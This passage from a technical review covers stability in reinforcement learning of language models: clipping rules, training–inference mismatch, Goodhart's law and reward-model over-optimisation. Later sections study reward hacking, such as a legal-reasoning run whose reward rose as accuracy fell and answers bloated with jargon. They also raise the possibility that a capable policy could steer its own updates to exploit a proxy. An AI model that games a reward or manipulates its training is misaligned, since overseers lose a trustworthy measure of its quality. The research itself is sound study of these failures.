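| MiniRL | ratio to the recomputed probability leaves 0.8–1.28 | none | growing mismatch, collapse |
| MiniRL with a cap | as for MiniRL | 3 | earlier collapse |
| DPPO | estimated TV distance exceeds 0.15, or KL divergence exceeds 0.05 | none | stable, near-perfect reward |

The three rules that discard gradients do so only when the token's probability has moved in the direction its advantage favours. The test also included GRPO, which clips the ratio to the generation program's probability. Qi and colleagues do not list it among the methods that collapsed.

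PG-IS and CISPO have no trust region, and their failure suggests that language-model training needs one even at its typical learning rates, which are very low, around one millionth. The cap of 3 made the results worse. Qi and colleagues suspect that it weakens the gradients of rare tokens, whose ratios vary the most, but they did not test this explanation separately.

### Where to measure the distance from

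After generation, the training program processes the finished text at the old weights and recomputes every token's probability. MiniRL limits how far the policy moves from these recomputed probabilities. Measuring changes from them is common practice in open-source software.

Suppose the generation program gives a token a probability of 0.90, and the training program gives it 0.45 at the same weights. An update then lowers the training program's probability to 0.38. The ratio of this new probability to the training program's earlier one is 0.84, which is inside the clipping interval, but its ratio to the generation program's probability is 0.42. If the token's advantage is negative, MiniRL would keep this gradient and GRPO would discard it.

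To check that the starting point was responsible, Qi and colleagues changed only that in the stable KL version of DPPO. The mismatch grew and performance collapsed. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between methods, because only one thing changed. They add that using the generation program's probabilities cuts the computation needed for training by about 25 per cent, because it avoids an extra pass through the text.

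The Qwen developers, whose work Qi and colleagues cite for MiniRL, treat mismatch and staleness as separate problems. They limit staleness by clipping against recomputed probabilities and reduce mismatch by changing the software. They pay particular attention to mixture-of-experts models, where inconsistent routing makes the mismatch worse. Qi and colleagues instead used a small model without experts and chose a number format that exposes the mismatch.

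These positions may be compatible. If the two programs agree closely, the recomputed probabilities nearly match the original ones, so it hardly matters which the trust region uses. The collapse shows that recomputed probabilities are unsafe when the mismatch can grow unchecked. Qi and colleagues did not repeat the comparison in their larger experiments, where every method used the generation program's probabilities.

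### A small share of the updates

Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilise PG-IS. They discarded a token's gradient only if the answer had a negative advantage and the token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5 from its value at generation. This prevented the collapse. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose, and 0.5 also failed when the fall was measured from the recomputed probability.

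At most 0.5 per cent of the updates crossed the 0.5 threshold. With 512 answers of 2,000 tokens each, that can still be about 5,000 tokens. The share of these updates rose as the reward became more erratic. A common cause, such as a growing mismatch, could explain this correlation, but the experiment with the restriction shows that removing these updates prevents the collapse.

The mismatch probably accounts for part of these large falls, because a fall measured from the probability at generation includes the difference between the two programs as well as any change in the weights. This would explain why the same threshold failed when Qi and colleagues measured only the change since the recomputation.

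The result also provides little evidence about the weakness that Qi and colleagues emphasise, which is that ratio clipping tolerates changes such as a drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.80. That drop is too small to count as harmful in this test, where a harmful update lowers a probability by at least 0.5. Such an update has a ratio of at most 0.5, so ordinary clipping at 0.8 would discard every harmful update, provided that it uses the generation program's probabilities.

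Penalised tokens may be riskier because the probability they lose can go to bad alternatives missing from the batch, as in the three-action example. Qi and colleagues suggest instead that heavily penalising a high-probability token can damage what the model has already learned.

### What a reward curve can reveal

Qi and colleagues tracked reward and mismatch but did not compare the surrogate's gain with the true gain for individual updates. The collapses are therefore consistent with illusory improvements but do not show that they occurred. The surrogate might also have fallen, or it might have barely risen, as in the collapsed Atari agents.

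The next batch gives a rough measure of the true return. For a model that solves half of its problems, 512 independent answers give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The real error is larger because several answers to the same problem are not independent. This precision is enough to detect a collapse, but not a loss of half a percentage point from one update.

A direct test could separate the sources of error by measuring four gains for the same update:

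1. the surrogate's gain on the training batch
2. its gain on a held-out batch from the old policy
3. the change in average reward when the training program generates the new answers
4. the change in average reward when the generation program does

All four would use the old policy's average reward with the generation program as the baseline. The drop from the first to the second measures selection on noise, the drop from the second to the third measures the effect of the state-visit shift, and the difference between the third and the fourth measures the mismatch after the update. The third measurement would be slow because training software is not built for generating text.

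### What clipping costs in learning speed

Clipping can also discard useful gradients. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and then removed the clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The reward rose substantially faster. Standard clipping had mostly affected tokens with probabilities below about 0.15.

Removing only the upper limit for rare tokens kept the model's choices varied but did not speed up learning much. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but the reward later dropped as the model's choices became too uniform. Removing both limits worked best.

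Qi and colleagues also listed the tokens that clipping affected most often in a 4-billion-parameter model. They emphasise numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", and conclude that clipping interferes with reasoning. The lists also contain "the", commas and blank spaces. Common tokens will appear often in any such count, so without each token's overall frequency, the lists do not show that clipping affects reasoning words at a higher rate than other tokens.

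### Larger models

Qi and colleagues next compared DPPO with GRPO and CISPO in five larger experiments on about 13,000 maths problems. They measured accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaging over 32 answers to each question.

| Model and training method | What happened to the other methods |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B base model, with experts | CISPO collapsed; GRPO improved more slowly than DPPO |
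| The same, with routing replay | both did worse than DPPO without replay |
| Qwen3-30B, already trained to reason | GRPO collapsed |
| Qwen3-8B base model, without experts | CISPO declined, mainly on AIME 2025 |
| Qwen3-30B base model, training only small added matrices | CISPO fluctuated |

DPPO remained stable and finished above GRPO in all five. Routing replay records which experts the generation program selected and makes the training program use the same ones. Adding it improved DPPO further, which suggests that reducing the mismatch and limiting the policy change help in different ways.

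The large falls in probability that destabilised PG-IS do not explain GRPO's collapse in the third experiment, because GRPO measured its ratios from the generation program's probabilities and so had already discarded the gradients associated with those falls. Smaller changes may have accumulated, or rewarded tokens may have contributed. The experimental settings do not list repeats with different random seeds, so it is hard to tell how often such a collapse would occur.

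DPPO worked about equally well with TV distance thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20, whereas GRPO was more sensitive to its upper clipping limit. The simple estimate, which tracks only the sampled token, performed about as well as one that also tracked the 20 most likely tokens. Cai and colleagues also found no benefit from tracking more tokens, and report that doing so made the threshold very hard to tune. Their best rule, which weights the KL divergence by the old probability, raised average scores by 50 per cent on maths and 14 per cent on coding relative to the standard PPO rule. These comparisons again use benchmark scores, which can rise because training is faster as well as because fewer updates fail.

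### Training on a learned reward

Qi and colleagues also compared GRPO and DPPO on open-ended tasks, using a learned model of human preferences as the reward. DPPO raised the reward faster and further for both models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. In one Qwen3-4B run, DPPO's reward was 51.3 after 150 steps and 70.3 after 450, while GRPO's was 36.7 and then 45.2.

They then tested the models from step 150 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges their answers against a reference model's. The win rates below include a version that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers:

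| Model | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.4% | 59.4% |
| GRPO | 72.2% | 77.1% |
| DPPO | 79.9% | 80.9% |

Later models had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores. The improvement in the surrogate was real, since the return it approximates had also gone up. The scores fell because the learned reward had stopped tracking the quality of the answers.

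### Leaving out whole answers

Li and colleagues also tested their proposal in training. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a set of about 17,000 maths problems, using different programs for generation and training, and tested it on AIME 2025. To measure the mismatch, they averaged the log probabilities of each answer's tokens under both programs, took the absolute difference, and averaged it over the answers. (Opposite errors within an answer cancel in this measure, so it can miss a few tokens with large differences.)

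With PPO's clipping, the mismatch was larger and the AIME score worse than with unclipped token ratios. Li and colleagues point out that clipping does not limit a penalised token whose ratio is very high. If the generation program gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.1, the token's gradient gets a weight of 100. This may be dangerous, but it does not explain why clipping did worse, because the unclipped surrogate gives the token the same weight. It also does not match the updates that Qi and colleagues identified as harmful, whose ratios were at most 0.5.

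Training became stable when Li and colleagues left out either every answer in which the KL divergence exceeded 0.05 at any token or every answer with an average divergence above 0.001. When they doubled both limits, neither worked alone, but training was stable when they used the two together. Li and colleagues suggest that the per-token limit removes answers with extreme tokens, while the average limit removes answers with many small changes. But using both limits also excludes at least as many answers as using either alone, so the improvement could come from stricter filtering.

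The theory behind the method does not guarantee this stability. A limit of 0.05 is 500 times the divergence in the numerical example for the theory's bounds, and even that divergence was too large to guarantee an improvement. The limit on the largest divergence also favours short answers. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it, independently of the others, 90 per cent of 1,000-token answers stay within the limit, but only 37 per cent of 10,000-token answers do. Li and colleagues acknowledge this bias and propose versions that correct for length.

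DeepSeek adopted a similar filter for a production model. Its developers generate a large batch of answers and split it into several parts, so the policy has changed by the time they train on the later parts. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), they leave out an answer if its advantage is negative and the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that generated it is too large. They keep answers with a positive advantage even when the divergence is large.

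DeepSeek reports that the filter "improves stability in certain training scenarios", which is not a claim that it helps in every case. The filter's focus on penalised answers agrees with the experiment by Qi and colleagues, although DeepSeek removes whole answers instead of single tokens. DeepSeek also changed its separate KL penalty, weighting the estimate by the probability ratio so that its gradient is correct on average for text from an older policy. Because the training system included several such changes, the final model's success cannot show how much the filter contributed.

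### One ratio for the whole answer

The Qwen developers had a related problem when they trained mixture-of-experts models with GRPO. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that the experts a model selected for the same text changed between updates, which made the token ratios unstable and could stop training from converging. The developers first fixed this by reusing the old policy's choice of experts when they computed the new probabilities, but this required extra memory and communication and could limit what the model could learn.

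They then replaced the token ratios with GSPO's single ratio per answer. *HISPO* (2026), which builds on GSPO, gives the formula:

$$s = (r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T)^{1/T}$$

GSPO's ratio s is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and GSPO clips it once for the whole answer. In a 1,000-token answer, a single token with a ratio of 100 raises s to only 1.005 if all the other ratios are 1. An occasional change in which experts process a token therefore has little effect on s, but so does a large, real change in one token's probability.

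Despite its name, the sequence ratio does not correct for the state-visit shift. If every token in a 1,000-token answer becomes 1 per cent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely, but s is only 1.01. Taking the geometric mean avoids the enormous variance of the full product but loses the product's correction for the shift. It also divides each answer's gradient by the answer's length, so when answers differ in length, the surrogate's slope at the old policy no longer exactly matches the slope of the true return.

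The success of GSPO may come mainly from its clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tests this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with and without the sequence ratio as a weight. Both versions clipped whole answers, and their learning curves mostly overlapped. This suggests that the weighting matters little when clipping is used, but it does not show what would happen without clipping.

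### Keeping every token's gradient

MiniMax's CISPO caps the weight on each token's gradient, which, as Lambert explains, adds some bias but reduces variance. The training program treats the capped weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the value of the CISPO objective is not an estimate of the gain in return. To compare estimated and true gains, one has to compute the ordinary surrogate separately.

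*MiniMax-M1* (2025) compares CISPO with GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, CISPO scored higher than both on AIME 2024 after the same number of training steps, and matched DAPO's score in half the steps. This result does not show that CISPO remains stable in longer runs or with a larger mismatch.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) also cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO performed best in the long run among recent algorithms for language models. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, however, CISPO collapsed on the small model and on one of the large ones, though not on that same large model when routing replay reduced the mismatch. Nothing in CISPO stops the policy from moving further, so its stability may depend on how closely the two programs agree and how many steps are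 taken on each batch.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a version of CISPO for MiniMax's newer models, with different upper and lower limits on the weights. CISPO can therefore work in a production system, but without a matching run under another rule, we cannot tell whether it kept the training stable. The original report also gives a formula that adds PPO's rule for discarding gradients to CISPO, so developers could keep the capped weights and restore a limit on the policy's movement.

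## How far this is a case of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The surrogate is a measure used as a target, so the law seems to apply. But people also apply the law to badly chosen rewards, which need different remedies.

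Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation that destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it. They distinguish four mechanisms:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the score | A basketball team that drafts by height alone misses the best player |
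| Extremal | Selection reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy worked | A straight-line fit fails outside the range of the data |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal | Many windmills in one area slow the wind that the plan relied on |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the proxy | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

### Which variants fit the surrogate

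Selection on noise is the regressional kind. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out its size when the true value and the noise are independent and normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\text{variance of true value}}{\text{variance of true value} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

points of true value. The ratio of true to claimed gain for a small gradient step has the same form. In the coin-toss example the fraction is zero, because no policy is better than any other.

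This fraction is never negative, so normally distributed noise exaggerates a gain but does not, on average, turn it into a loss. Noise with occasional extreme errors can turn a gain into a loss. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Whole-sequence probability ratios, which give a few runs enormous weights, are closer to this case than clipped single-step ratios.

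The surrogate's other error looks like the extremal kind. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a model that leaves out higher-order terms because they are small in the observed region, and that becomes inaccurate when selection moves to a region where they matter. The go/stop agent's surrogate fits this description exactly, because it is a straight line that leaves out the squared term in the true gain.

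Distance from the old policy explains only part of the error. In a task with a single decision, a surrogate with exact advantages stays correct however far the policy moves. The error arises only when an early action changes how often later states occur. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the causal form of Goodhart's law requires no uncertainty, which fits the go/stop agent, whose advantages are exact. The shift in state visits therefore has a causal mechanism, and the extremal form describes when its effect becomes large.

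Adversarial Goodhart has no counterpart here, because gradient ascent has no objective other than the surrogate. A policy could in principle choose its actions during data collection to steer its own update, but the failures in the earlier experiments can all be explained without this. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-series models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but that judgement does not extend to today's much more capable models.

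### Whether "approximation error" is the better name

Li and colleagues describe the discrepancy as "approximation errors between the surrogate and the true objective". There is a good case for preferring this plainer description to "Goodhart", which suggests that somebody chose the wrong target. The state-visit error has an exact formula and shrinks with the square of the step size, so a shorter step reduces it.

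Lambert similarly distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training data but badly on new data from the same task. In over-optimisation, the model really does improve on the metric, but the metric differs from the goal. By this definition, selecting on a noisy batch is overfitting.

A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, argues that the regressional kind is not Goodhart's law. If players' average ability rises with height across the whole range, then height is as good a guide among the tallest players as among the rest. Height was already an imperfect guide, and selecting on it has not made it worse.

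Gao and colleagues, however, count overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Ilyas and colleagues also use the term "proxy", warning that the surrogate might not be "an accurate proxy for the true reward".

The better reply is that "approximation error" leaves out the effect of optimisation. Maximising the surrogate favours policies whose gains it overstates, so a measure that could err in either direction tends to be too high once it becomes the target. This matches the popular version of Goodhart's law and answers the basketball objection as far as batches are concerned.

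Both names are accurate, but they can suggest different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat and says to "just use Bayes!", which means discounting each score for the luck it probably contains. Multiplying every claimed gain by the same fraction would not change which policy scores highest, so the discount has to be larger for policies with noisier estimates, as in POIS. This discount would not correct the state-visit error, which remains when there is no noise.

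### How a reward model differs

A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Training then uses its score as the reward. Like the surrogate, the reward model is a proxy, but it lacks three of the surrogate's safeguards.

The surrogate is derived from the true return, which guarantees that the two have the same gradient at the old policy. With a reward model, by contrast, a small shift towards higher scores improves the answers only if higher-scoring answers tend to be better among those the policy currently writes. This is often true, but the way the reward model is built doesn't guarantee it.

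Each new batch also gives a new surrogate, whose slope at the new policy is correct apart from estimation error. The surrogate's accuracy depends on how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the batch, and this distance returns to zero every round. A reward model's accuracy depends on how far the policy's answers are from those in the reward model's training data, which can be a growing distance throughout the run. A hundred small updates could therefore keep the surrogate accurate while taking the policy far outside the range in which the reward model is reliable.

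Running the new policy enough times reveals an error in the surrogate, because the average reward fails to rise as predicted. If the reward model's scores are wrong, however, the next batch contains the same mistake because the same model scores it, so detecting the mistake requires a separate judge.

### When new data do not repair the damage

Re-anchoring corrects the surrogate, but the damaged policy still collects the next batch. Suppose a failed update has left the go/stop agent at p = 0.999. The agent earns a reward only when it goes and then stops, which happens in about one run in a thousand. A batch of 500 runs contains no reward 61 per cent of the time, and the optimiser can learn nothing from such a batch.

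Clipping also slows the recovery. If the probability of stopping rises by 20 per cent per update, it takes 26 updates to get from 0.001 back to 0.1, even with exact advantages and unlimited data.

In the collapsed Atari agents, missing data was probably not the main obstacle, since the policy still tried every action. Moalla and colleagues found that most units in the policy network's last hidden layer had become inactive, so the network gave the same output for every input. They also gave saved copies of the network a fixed amount of training to imitate a randomly initialised one. The remaining error rose sharply for copies saved around the time of the collapse, which suggests that the network had lost much of its ability to learn from any data. Missing data may have made matters worse, because in most tasks the critic's representation deteriorated after the policy had declined and rewards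 had become rarer.

Fresh samples also did not prevent the collapses that Qi and colleagues studied, in which the mismatch between training and inference grew from round to round. Restoring weights saved before the failure is more reliable than continuing to train, if someone notices the failure in time.

### Two gaps in one training run

Training a language model on a learned reward can produce two separate gaps. The surrogate gap is the difference between the gain estimated by the surrogate and the true gain in measured reward. The reward gap is the difference between measured reward and what people wanted. The falling AlpacaEval scores in Qi and colleagues' Qwen3-4B runs are an example of the reward gap.

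Gao and colleagues point out that the reward gap has more than one source. The reward model's output can differ from the human labels, and the labels can differ from what people really want, for example when labellers choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked.

Closing the surrogate gap can widen the reward gap. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt:

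| Answer | Starting probability | True acceptability | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

At the start, measured reward and acceptability are positively correlated because answer 3 is rare. Suppose two teams train on this reward. One has an unreliable surrogate, and its run stalls when the three probabilities are 0.92, 0.02 and 0.06. The other fixes its surrogate so that every reported gain in measured reward is real, and it trains until the model always gives answer 3.

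| Policy | Average measured reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| Unreliable surrogate, stalled run | 0.618 | 0.864 |
| Accurate surrogate, completed run | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The second team gains another 0.022 in measured reward but loses more than half of the acceptability that the first team reached. This loss comes from a flaw in the reward. The unreliable surrogate had accidentally limited how far training could exploit that flaw.

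*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a rule for stopping training early. Assuming the true reward lies within a known angle of the proxy, the rule stops training before the return under any reward function within that angle starts to fall. Because the rule is cautious, it can stop too soon and give up some true reward.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the reward gap using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

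The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α determines the early gain and β determines the later decline, and their values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the decline began.

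The surrogate gap does not explain the fall in the PPO runs, because PPO was maximising the proxy score as its return, and that score rose. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy's answers moved away from those the reward model was trained on.

An explicit penalty on distance from the initial policy worked like early stopping, since it did not change the gold score at any given distance. PPO's built-in limit on distance from the most recent policy seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but the reason for this difference was unclear.

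"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also calculates the effect of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model k times during optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, this adds βd log k to the final gold score. Retraining updates the reward model in roughly the way that a new batch updates the surrogate.

### Findings since 2025

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the reward model over four rounds, with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimisation shrank, but a small amount remained after four rounds under every design they tried. For most methods, the gains diminished after the third round. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives.

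Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was robust. Policies that carried over weights from earlier rounds often failed to recover from over-optimising an early reward model, even when later feedback was better. The models were small, and the gold model again stood in for people. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern of over-optimisation as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

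Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of human comparisons can support. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the allowed KL divergence from the starting policy, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the comparisons are the limiting factor, allowing the policy to move further does not raise this ceiling. More data raises it slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37 per cent.

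In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, although log M itself fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the surrogate gap could not affect their results.

Keeping policy updates small does not remove the gap between the measured reward and the quality it is meant to measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal reasoning in which measured reward rose from −0.35 at step 15 to −0.09 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 held-out questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations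 and legal jargon.

The logged KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007, less than the 0.01 that TRPO allows in one update. If this were the divergence between whole answers, accuracy on sampled answers could fall by at most about 8 percentage points between the two checkpoints. The figure is therefore probably an average per token, and whole answers may have changed much more.
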